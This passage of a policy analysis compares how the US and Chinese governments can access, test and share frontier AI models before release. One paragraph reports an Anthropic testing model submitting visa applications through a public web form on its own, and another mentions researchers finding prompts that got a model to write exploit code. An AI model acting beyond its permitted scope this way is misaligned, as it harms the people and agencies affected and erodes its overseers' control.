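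The thirty-day window is a maximum, and a company could offer five days. Thirty days include about 21 working days, just above the 20 in the European Union's code of practice. A shorter window would limit the NSA mainly to tests it had already prepared.

The same clause makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These protect the company against, for example, an official who copies the model or an agency that uses it for something other than testing. But under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. If the NSA leaked the Seattle company's secrets, the company would have to rely on a separate agreement or some other law.

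Under Section 3(b)(iii) of the order, the developer and the government together choose which outside organisations, called trusted partners, get early access. The order does not define a trusted partner or set any criteria. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware noted that the administration was already in conflict with Anthropic, which had sued after the Defense Department labelled it a supply chain risk.

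Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 may be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. If the Seattle company never contacts the NSA, section 3 provides no way to penalize it or delay the release.

This clause governs only how officials may read section 3, so it is not a general ban on compulsion. Section 5(a) preserves whatever authority agencies hold under other laws. The government does have means of compulsion. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

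The order also treats covered models as useful tools. Under section 2, CISA is to help federal agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get access to these models where appropriate. This gives the government a reason to want early access even to a model it does not expect to be dangerous.

The Congressional Research Service said the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria cover too few models, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also expected participants to face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and earlier safety tests. The order does not require companies to answer, but any that did would be giving the NSA grey-box access. The service also noted that if sensitive details of many models end up in federal systems, those systems become a more attractive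 target for hackers.

### The framework nobody outside can read

The agencies had until 1 August to turn section 3 into a working framework, and a White House official told reporters on 3 August that they had met the deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the White House would discuss the framework with companies the next day, but the official gave no details of its contents. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the administration had not disclosed the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework.

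Axios reported, according to the Croatian news site tportal in *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft of the framework and that the administration was in touch with many more companies. The framework was expected to set out how a developer asks for a decision on its model, the standards for confidentiality, security and intellectual property, and which partners receive early access.

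The testing method and the criteria for covered models would go only to developers and researchers who need them. The White House official added that the administration would not necessarily publish the unclassified parts either. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished.

The Seattle company can therefore learn more about the system than an outsider can. It may be told which abilities count and how the NSA will protect its model. A foreign diplomat has only the executive order and a few remarks by officials, with no public record of any model passing through the system. The diplomat can work out what the government is prepared to receive, but not how often or for how long it receives anything.

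It is also unclear which agency does the testing once the 30 days begin. Section 3(b) refers only to "the Federal Government". Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that CAISI plays a part in the framework. CAISI had completed 40 evaluations by May, so it would be an obvious choice for much of the work, but the NSA makes the final decision on which models qualify.

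### A small centre, moving closer to the White House

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November 2026. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became its director in April 2026, but the administration reportedly forced him out after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

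OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that testing the most advanced systems takes expertise and resources that no single American state can fully match. OpenAI also wants a single national regime to replace separate state laws, so it has a commercial reason to prefer a strong federal tester. Its point about resources is still fair, because a centre with $10 million a year has to test products from some of the richest companies in the world and depends on those companies for access.

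The tests are getting harder to design because many new models work as agents, which carry out a long series of steps without a person directing each one. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that no standard process exists for testing how safely agents act. Older methods check only the final result, so an agent that books the right flight but makes a serious mistake on the way still gets full marks. To catch the mistake, testers need a record of every step, which they have to get from the developer if the model is unreleased.

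CAISSI used to publish some of its findings, including an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but it now publishes much less. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped releasing reports on how safely AI systems performed. By early November the administration had given no public explanation.

Some information still reaches the public. On 28 October the American company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions developed in partnership with CAISSI. The questions concern procedures that have both legitimate and harmful uses, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, with the best at about 67%. The government had chosen chemistry as the subject, which shows that CAISSI is still interested in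 more than hacking. But Scale reported general patterns across many models, which is no substitute for a government report on one of them.

A centre can keep testing without publishing, and NIST's figure of 40 evaluations shows that this one was active until at least May. But outsiders now have less evidence, so the baseline argument's premise about belief is harder to defend for American testers than it was in 2025.

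Control of the centre has been shifting toward the White House. On 12 October Reuters relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

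The Associated Press described a looser arrangement four weeks later. Two former officials said that staff at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both stories rely mostly on unnamed sources. They differ on whether anyone has formally changed jobs but agree on who is gaining influence.

Critics of the move fear that political appointees could alter or bury findings that are awkward for the AI industry. Others think a centre close to the president might get more attention and money. It may well get more access too, since a developer would find it harder to turn down the White House than a small office at NIST. But deeper access will not make a report more believable if the White House can soften it before anyone else reads it.

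The security agencies have gained the most. The NSA has a role under the executive order, and in a memorandum of 5 June the president also told the agency's AI Security Center, among others, to help industry secure its data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service noted that this could include joint testing. In October the president put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force that coordinates federal policy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that such appointments frame model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy. In his view, this pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

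Private auditors may also take over some of the testing. In a voluntary accord with the president in September 2026, leading AI companies agreed to let independent auditors check whether their systems work as intended. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role that would leave for government testing. One answer is that officials can use classified knowledge that private auditors lack. But if companies can satisfy the White House with an auditor they choose, the Seattle company has less reason to give the government an unprotected version of its model.

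### Should anyone check the NSA's work?

*Strengthening EO 14409's Approach to Frontier AI*, the full proposal behind the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), makes the most detailed public criticism of the order's design. It mainly objects that the NSA director both helps set the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. No outside body with the right expertise is in a position to notice any flaw in the benchmark, such as a threshold too high to cover the Seattle company's model or a test of a skill that matters little in real attacks.

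There are still good reasons to keep such a test secret. A model may learn published questions during training and then score well without having the general skill. Max Fenkell, Scale AI's head of policy, gave this as a reason for governments to have their own tests and keep the data out of circulation. Anthropic credited government testers with deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling, and some of that knowledge is classified. A realistic test of hacking might involve software flaws that the NSA knows about and the vendors don't. Publishing the threshold might also encourage a company to train its model to score just below it.

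These arguments apply to the questions, the scores and perhaps the threshold, but they are much weaker for the rest of the framework. The NSA could publish how long it usually keeps a model, or how it stops its staff from copying one, without helping anyone cheat. The criteria for trusted partners need even less secrecy, because a bank that wants early access has to know how to qualify.

The Federation proposes keeping the benchmark classified and having the Defense Department appoint outside assessors. These would come from government-funded research centres run by universities or non-profits, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.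 Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA.

The Federation concedes that another assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable. Time may be the harder constraint for the Seattle company's model, because the testers would lose any days the assessor used during the 30-day window. The assessor could avoid this by checking the benchmark itself before any model arrives.

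The proposed centres' independence is also in doubt. They have little to gain from flattering a developer, but they have long-standing ties to the agencies that would set the test, which the Federation counts as an advantage. A laboratory with Defense Department contracts could well catch a technical error by the NSA, but a foreign government would have much less reason to accept the laboratory's word that the NSA had tested a model honestly.

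## How the two compare, and what each government could still compel

The first premise about offers is that a state can offer only access it has or can obtain. The table compares the access each government has now. The United States has two columns because CAISI's agreements with developers and Executive Order 14409 work separately.

| | China: filings with the CAC | United States: CAISSI agreements | United States: Executive Order 14409 |
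|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Compulsory, though the test accounts rest on practice more than on law | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Trigger | A plan to offer generative AI to the mainland public | A developer signs and supplies a model | A developer asks the NSA to rule on a model |
| Timing | Before launch, for as many rounds as officials want | Before and after release; length of tests not public | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
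| Depth | Grey-box: documents and test accounts, with safeguards on | Grey-box: often includes versions with reduced safeguards | Not public |
| Subject tested | Mostly political and social content | Dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, chemistry and biology | Hacking |
| Who tests | The developer, then CAC offices or unnamed agencies | CAISSI, with evaluators from other agencies | The NSA decides; the testers are not named |
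| What is published | Names and filing numbers of accepted services | Very little since summer 2026 | Only the order itself |
| Models never released | Not covered | Only if the developer offers them | Only if the developer offers them |

### Compulsion and depth

The government that compels more disclosure seems to learn less about what its models can do. China requires every public AI service to file, but its officials mainly learn whether a chatbot produces forbidden content. Levy and Perl (2026) observe in *Bounding the Black Box* that Chinese rules sort AI systems chiefly by their capacity to shape political discourse. American testers have no right to see anything, yet they receive unreleased models and check them for abilities that could kill people.

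This is mostly right as a description of late 2026, but access can be deeper in one respect and shallower in another. American testers' access to versions with reduced safeguards reveals more about what a model can do. Chinese officials can insist on knowing where the training data came from and what instructions the annotators followed, which an American tester learns only if the company chooses to share it. The American access is better for someone worried about a virus, but the Chinese access might be better for someone who suspects that a developer trained its model on stolen data.

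Small changes in wording are also more likely to change the results of the Chinese tests. Levy and Perl cite experiments in which leading models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time after such changes. A model that refuses 97% of the forbidden questions as its developer worded them could drop below the Chinese standard's 95% if an official rephrased them. This matters less to a tester with an unprotected version, because the result does not depend on how reliably the model refuses.

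Two countries are too few to show why CAISI's voluntary access is deeper than the CAC's compulsory access. Companies may show more to a partner than to an inspector, but the agencies' different purposes would explain the contrast just as well, since the CAC regulates content and CAISI tests security. The United States has also had a compulsory rule aimed at dangerous capabilities, which President Biden introduced in 2023, and members of Congress have proposed a stronger one.

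Both systems work poorly for a model that a company keeps for its own use. The executive order's 30-day window is counted back from a planned release, so there would be no way to set it for such a model, even if the Seattle company volunteered one for testing.

A government can learn what a model inside a company has done months late, and from the company itself. In October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its testing models had submitted 19 visa applications through a public web form in August and one in May, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The department had processed none of them. Anthropic had discovered the incidents only in late September.

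### What Chinese law could compel

Three national laws could take Chinese officials further than the filing system does.

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for this help. Neither article mentions AI or limits how much help an agency may ask for. On a broad reading, an agency could ask a developer for a copy of its weights. On a narrower reading, "in accordance with the law" means the agency needs a specific power from another statute.

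The Data Security Law of 2021 comes closer to providing one. It defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, which easily covers a file of weights. Under Article 35, the police and state security agencies can obtain data to protect national security or investigate crimes after a strict approval procedure, and whoever holds the data must cooperate. The fine for refusing is at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), and a large developer would worry far less about that than about losing the state's permission to operate.

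The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give the same agencies technical support for the same purposes. Weights are of little use to officials who cannot run them, and a developer's engineers could help them do so. The January 2026 amendments added no duty to hand over models.

The Chinese state can also influence a company from within. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to name one of the subsidiary's three directors. A director can ask questions that an outside regulator might not think of. But the subsidiary mainly ran news and video apps, and a board seat reveals much less about a model than testing it would.

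The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Such travel limits help keep expertise in the country, but officials learn nothing from them about what a model can do.

The state has therefore used shareholdings and travel limits on AI companies, but neither gives it access to a model. The three laws might, but there is no well-documented case of an agency using them to obtain a developer's weights. The lack of such a case is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because Article 7 requires anyone who helps an intelligence agency to keep it secret, and outsiders probably wouldn't hear of it.

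### Can Beijing see anything it wants?

Many people outside China assume, with good reason, that the Chinese government can compel developers to give it access to their models. The laws are broad, a developer is unlikely to stop a state security agency in court, and no Chinese company can risk a lasting conflict with the Communist Party. If a senior leader wanted to examine a particular model, the developer would most likely hand it over.

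However, seeing any one model is much easier than monitoring all of them. The CAC already seems to struggle with the volume of filings. An intelligence agency may have better engineers than a provincial CAC office, but it too would have to know which model to ask for, and a company's most worrying model may be one that no official has heard of.

Chinese regulators also bargain with AI companies, which know that officials want a strong industry as well as an obedient one. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft of the Interim Measures that would have made providers responsible for ensuring that their training data was true and accurate. The final text, three months later, required them only to take effective measures to improve the data. It also spelled out an exemption for models that a company does not offer to the public. That exemption, which regulators wrote after hearing objections,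 is the largest gap in China's access.

None of this would protect a developer from a determined demand by the leadership. But it makes it unlikely that officials in Beijing already have a detailed picture of what every leading Chinese model can do.

### The reporting rule that lapsed

The American government has compelled AI companies to report to it before. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The order applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The Commerce Department could change both. A company that was developing such a model, or intended to, had to report:

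- its plans for training, and how it protected the training from intruders;
- who owned and held the weights, and how it guarded them;
- the results of its red-team tests, and what it had done about the dangers they revealed.

At the end of January 2024, companies were about to begin filing safety-test results (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports that September but had not finalized it when President Trump took office. He revoked Biden's order in January 2025, as the law firm Ropes & Gray notes.

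The duty to report depended on computing power, so the Seattle company would have had to report even a model it never meant to release. Neither current American arrangement requires that. Officials got limited information, though, because they could read the company's account of its own tests but had no right to run the model.

A later president could issue a similar order without a new statute, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Defense Production Act, most of which expires periodically. Compulsory access under this power lasted little more than a year, and a foreign negotiator would have to take that into account before relying on its return.

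### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, including those in the United States and on its own staff. The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

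The government was reacting to a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. They had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic replied that the weakness was minor. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

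The department used an "is informed" letter. Under the Export Administration Regulations, its Bureau of Industry and Security can privately tell a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export, without first making a public rule. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, a legal website. It is not known to have used one against a particular frontier model before.

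The letter cited two provisions, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. One, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia. The other, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology. Neither provision fit well. The letter applied to foreigners from every country, including Britons and Canadians, and named no military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

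A harder question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the weights are the clearest case because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's weights never leave its servers, so a control on them alone would affect only employees who are neither U.S. citizens nor permanent residents. To reach ordinary users, the Commerce Department had to treat typing a prompt and reading the answer as an export.

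Harvard Law Review considers this a stretch. A user never sees the weights or the source code. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to a technology does not alone count as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The department could answer that a foreign company might ask the model enormous numbers of questions and train a rival on the replies, which is known as distillation. But the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner ordinary compiled software as releasing its source code, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the code from the software. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it.

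The government eased the controls in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let what he called "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). He lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

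Anthropic's own list of commitments went further. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, the company promised government evaluators expanded early access to the models and their safeguards. It also promised to assign technical staff to work with the evaluators and to supply computing power for their tests. Anthropic described these commitments as building on nearly two years of cooperation, so it might have offered some of them anyway.

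The letter of 12 June let officials shut a product down but gave them no right to examine anything. The product's maker then promised to show them more of its future products. Officials can therefore gain access through a power unrelated to inspection, if a company can't risk having that power used against it.

### Pressure without a statute

The effect may have spread to other developers. OpenAI had planned an open release of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it launched the model on 26 June for only a small group of partners. The administration approved a broad launch about twelve days later. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after what had happened to Anthropic, complying with such a request was not truly voluntary. The think tank is a persistent critic of the administration, and OpenAI had its own reasons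 to cooperate. Even so, OpenAI treated the request as more than advice when it delayed the broad launch of a flagship product because officials asked.

The US government can also put pressure on developers through its purchasing. It can write testing rights into a contract, but only developers that want the business have a reason to accept them. The Defense Department tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over a contract for AI services on classified systems. OpenAI signed a contract for such services a day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress. But Anthropic went to court, and Rozenshtein calls the label "legally dubious".

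In October, after the visa applications came to light, the leaders of the president's Super Intelligence Force announced that AI companies must report such incidents immediately. They said "this notification and remediation process is not optional," but Curi and colleagues point out that they named no penalty for a company that fails to report. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the Force held its first official meeting a week later and discussed no new laws or rules. One of its leaders, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system through which developers give early warning of hacks, jailbreaks and similar events. The government would learn about problems after they had occurred, which is a poor substitute for testing a model beforehand.

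CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies that signed September's accord with the president have agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. These steps may produce useful records, but the announcement doesn't mention a right for officials to inspect them.

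### Bills for mandatory testing

A bill now in Congress would strengthen the US government's access to AI models. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, and information on its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before releasing it or deploying it after substantial changes.

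The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to do this and could take 30 more. The company would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, unless the government missed its deadline. If this became law, the United States could compel access to unreleased models to check them for dangerous capabilities.

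A testing bill may take a while to pass. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so a testing bill would need many Republican votes or the president's signature.

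Without such a law, a president who tried to impose a general licensing system would soon be challenged in court. Just Security argued after the June executive order that judges would immediately block any permitting scheme without a plausible basis in statute. The government can therefore press individual companies hard, but a rule for all of them probably has to come from Congress.

### What a reserve power is worth to a negotiator

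For a single request from a rival, a power that a government has never used may be nearly as good as a testing office that works every day. If the rival asked for proof that one particular model cannot help someone build a pathogen, a government with a strong reserve power could probably get the model within days. The letter to Anthropic took effect on the evening it arrived, and the company agreed to terms in under three weeks. Competent tests would take longer than the legal steps, since Charnock and colleagues found three weeks too short to design new ones.

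Such a power can less easily support a promise to test every powerful model for the next ten years, because each use gives someone a reason to resist the next. Eleven days after the June letter, the company Legion Legaltech sued, arguing among other things that the government can't restrict a model's answers because they are informational materials. The government lifted the controls a week later, but the next developer to receive such a letter would have good arguments to make in court.

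The ban also quickly caused political trouble. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, including whether other models had the same capability, who had carried out the technical evaluations, and whether anyone had asked the company to fix the problem first (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Rozenshtein thought a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. An administration might accept these consequences in an emergency, but probably not every few months to keep a promise to a rival.

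Export controls hurt a company most when it has customers to lose, so they are weaker against a model it uses only in-house. But a control on the model's weights, the kind lawyers find easiest to defend, would still bar many foreign researchers from working on the model. That alone might persuade the developer to let testers in.

China's reserve powers would meet less resistance. Lawsuits are a minor worry there, and no opposition party will question the minister. But a demand for weights would create a copy outside the company's control, and if news of it leaked, foreign customers would have one more reason to avoid Chinese AI services. A developer that has already published its weights would risk little, but the state would also gain nothing by demanding them. The agency making the demand would also need people who can test for dangerous capabilities. Shanghai AI Laboratory has some, though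 no rule connects them to the agencies that hold the powers.

Both states easily satisfy the first premise if "can obtain" includes anything a determined government could extract from one company once, so the premise hardly distinguishes them. It distinguishes them better when the offer has to last. The United States could now promise regular tests of dangerous capabilities, but only for as long as its developers agree. China could promise an official review of every public chatbot, but a rival would learn little about weapons or hacking from the review.

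A rival would also have more evidence of what the US government can compel than of what China's can. Bloomberg published the Commerce Department's letter four days after Anthropic received it, and what the company gave up to get its models back is also public. China's negotiators could cite its statutes to show that it could obtain a developer's weights, but they could not point to a public case of it doing so.

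## Whether a government can hand on the access it holds

The Seattle company and the Hangzhou company each plan to release a frontier model in one month. The Seattle company has given its model to CAISSI for testing, and the CAC has test accounts for the Hangzhou model. Each government wants to reassure the other about its own company's model, and it could offer any of five things:

- test methods: the questions, scoring rules and working practices that its testers use;
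- test results: what those testers found out about this model;
- a joint test at home: the rival's evaluators come and question the model beside local ones;
- remote queries: the rival's evaluators send prompts from their own country;
- inspection of the weights.

The table shows what each government already has, and who would have to agree before it could share it.

| Offer | US government has it? | Who must agree in the US | Chinese government has it? | Who must agree in China |
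|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Yes | The agencies that wrote them | Yes, mostly for content | The CAC and other agencies that wrote them |
| Test results | Yes | The agencies and the company | Yes, mostly on content | The CAC, and the company for its trade secrets |
| Joint test at home | Only for American evaluators | The company, and probably the Commerce Department | Only for Chinese officials | The CAC, the company and possibly the commerce ministry |
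| Remote queries from abroad | No | The company, and probably the Commerce Department | No | The company and possibly the CAC |
| Inspection of weights | No public sign of it | The company, and probably the Commerce Department | No public sign of it | The company and probably the commerce ministry |

### Methods and results

Test methods are the easiest to share because no developer has to agree. China has already published its 31 risks and the pass marks. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* also lists this among the aims of the talks.

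Secrecy rules cover some of the most useful methods. The cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is classified, and a federal employee who gives classified information to a foreign government commits a crime unless the president or the head of the agency has authorised it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that officials have also kept the rest of the testing framework from the American public. China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, protects secrets in science and technology as well as "work secrets", a lower category of official information whose release could cause harm. The CAC has not published the questions its own testers ask, and an official could not safely assume that neither category covers them.

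Even without these rules, neither side would want to share everything. A rival's developers could train their models on the test questions, and a good method for getting dangerous biological information out of a model would also help someone misuse one. The two sides could more easily discuss how long a test should take or how to record an agent's actions. That might improve testing in both countries, but Beijing would learn nothing about the Seattle model.

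Beijing would need the results for that. A CAISSI report on the Seattle model would probably contain company secrets, and the federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for an official to disclose them without legal authority. The penalty is up to a year in prison and the loss of the official's job. The nondisclosure clause in the Federal Register text of the executive order does not mention sharing with foreign governments, and the company could insist on terms that rule it out.

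The company could also agree to let a government share test results. In June 2024 the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and passed the results to its American counterpart. The two governments had signed a memorandum on AI safety that April, and Anthropic announced that the results had been shared. This shows that one government can give test results to another when the developer doesn't object. It is much weaker evidence that a developer would let the Chinese government have its results, because Britain and the United States are allies and both had working relationships with Anthropic.

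Congress could pass a law allowing officials to share results without the developer's consent, but the government might have to compensate the developer. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned health and safety data that a pesticide maker had given to the Environmental Protection Agency. The Supreme Court held that disclosing data submitted while the law guaranteed confidentiality could amount to taking the company's property, for which the government would owe compensation. Data submitted after the law changed, when the company knew the agency might disclose them, did not have this protection. If courts treated AI test results the same way, setting new terms for future models would cost the government less than breaking the terms on models already tested.

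China's filing system requires the Hangzhou company to show its documents to officials, but it gives those officials no right to show them to anyone else. Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires inspectors to keep state secrets, trade secrets and personal information confidential, and forbids them to provide any of these to others unlawfully. Since 2021 the Criminal Law has also made it a specific offence to illegally supply trade secrets to foreign organisations, with a sentence of up to five years, or more in serious cases.

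The CAC could still report that the Hangzhou model had passed, since it already publishes the names of accepted services. But the Americans would learn little from that about whether the model can write malware.

### Letting the rival ask the questions

In a joint test in the United States, a Chinese evaluator would sit next to a CAISI tester. The evaluator could choose the questions and watch the answers appear, which is more convincing than reading a report. But CAISI would need the Seattle company to agree to the visit. CAISI's agreements allow evaluators from other federal agencies to take part, and NIST's summary of them does not mention foreign evaluators.

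Holding the test in the United States would not avoid export controls. When a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner there, the regulations treat this as an export to the foreigner's country, a "deemed export". Lawyers dispute whether a model's answers count as technology. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department acted as if they did when it suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's models, using what the US Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) calls an "infrequently used authority". A cautious company would want a licence before letting a foreign visitor use its model.

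The visitor's employer could also be a problem. In March 2025 the department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which runs a Chinese platform for evaluating models, on its list of foreign organisations that need special licences for American technology. The United States would have to choose between relaxing its sanctions and turning away some of the Chinese specialists best able to run the test.

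An American visitor to the CAC would face similar rules. China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers Chinese citizens and organisations that supply controlled items to foreigners, even if the items stay in China. The 2023 revision of the Anti-Espionage Law extended its protection beyond state secrets to documents and data that bear on national security and interests. An engineer from Hangzhou who was asked to explain the model to the visitor should therefore get written permission first.

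But the CAC has more control over whether the test happens. The Hangzhou company needs the CAC's acceptance before launch and has already opened test accounts for officials. If the leadership approved the visit, the company would probably let the visitor use one of those accounts. The visitor would be talking to the same safeguarded model as the CAC. If the visitor wanted a version with reduced safeguards, the CAC would have to obtain it first.

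Remote queries avoid the travel but make control harder. CAISI can hardly lend Beijing its own login, so the Seattle company would need to open an account for the Chinese evaluators. OpenAI began blocking programmers in China from its interface in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by Chinese companies from its services, wherever they operate. Developers say they take such measures partly because they fear distillation. The Seattle company could limit the number of queries and monitor them, but the evaluators might then worry that it was learning which dangers they were looking for.

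Chinese data rules may also apply to remote queries. CAC guidance treats data stored in China as exported if someone abroad can look them up or download them. A company that exports "important data" needs a CAC security assessment. Answers from a chatbot probably don't count as important data, since Chinese companies already sell such services abroad, but technical records about the model might. Under Article 36 of the Data Security Law, companies also need official approval before they give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies. CAISI is neither, but the rule could apply to an American team that included the FBI.

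Ordinary remote access to a model that is due out in a month is worth little. Once the Hangzhou chatbot is public, American testers can probably question it as much as they like. Early access would matter mainly if it gave them time to prepare for a dangerous capability or let them use a version that the public will never get.

### Opening the weights

If the rival's specialists worked on the weights directly, they could run tampering tests, but they might also leave with a copy of the weights, the company's most valuable asset. De facto white-box access would be safer because it lets testers run analyses without copying anything. The specialists would learn almost nothing in a few minutes, so they would need computers, engineers and probably several weeks.

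The American government has no documented right to the Seattle weights, and export law is most likely to apply to this offer. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models. That May, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. After the events of June 2026, no company could safely assume it was free to show its weights to a rival state's testers. The law has room for an exception if a treaty called for one, since the export regulations already contain one for inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

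China also controls exports of some AI technology. In 2020 its commerce and science ministries added "AI interactive interface technology", including technology for understanding what users mean, to a catalogue of restricted exports. Companies need a licence from the provincial commerce department to export technology on the list. The entry seems broad enough to cover parts of a chatbot, yet DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have made their models' weights publicly downloadable.

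If the Hangzhou company plans to publish its weights as well, an offer to let Americans inspect them gives the Americans a month's head start. If it plans to keep them private, the offer is worth much more, but Chinese officials would first have to get the weights from the company.

### The same rules, different power to waive them

On paper, both governments face long lists of prohibitions, and China's may be longer, but the two countries differ in who can lift them. The US president can have a test method declassified or authorise its release, and the Commerce Department, which answers to him, can license an export. But the White House can't sign a confidentiality waiver for the Seattle company or make it submit its next model under a voluntary agreement. American negotiators could therefore promise Beijing only that they would ask the company.

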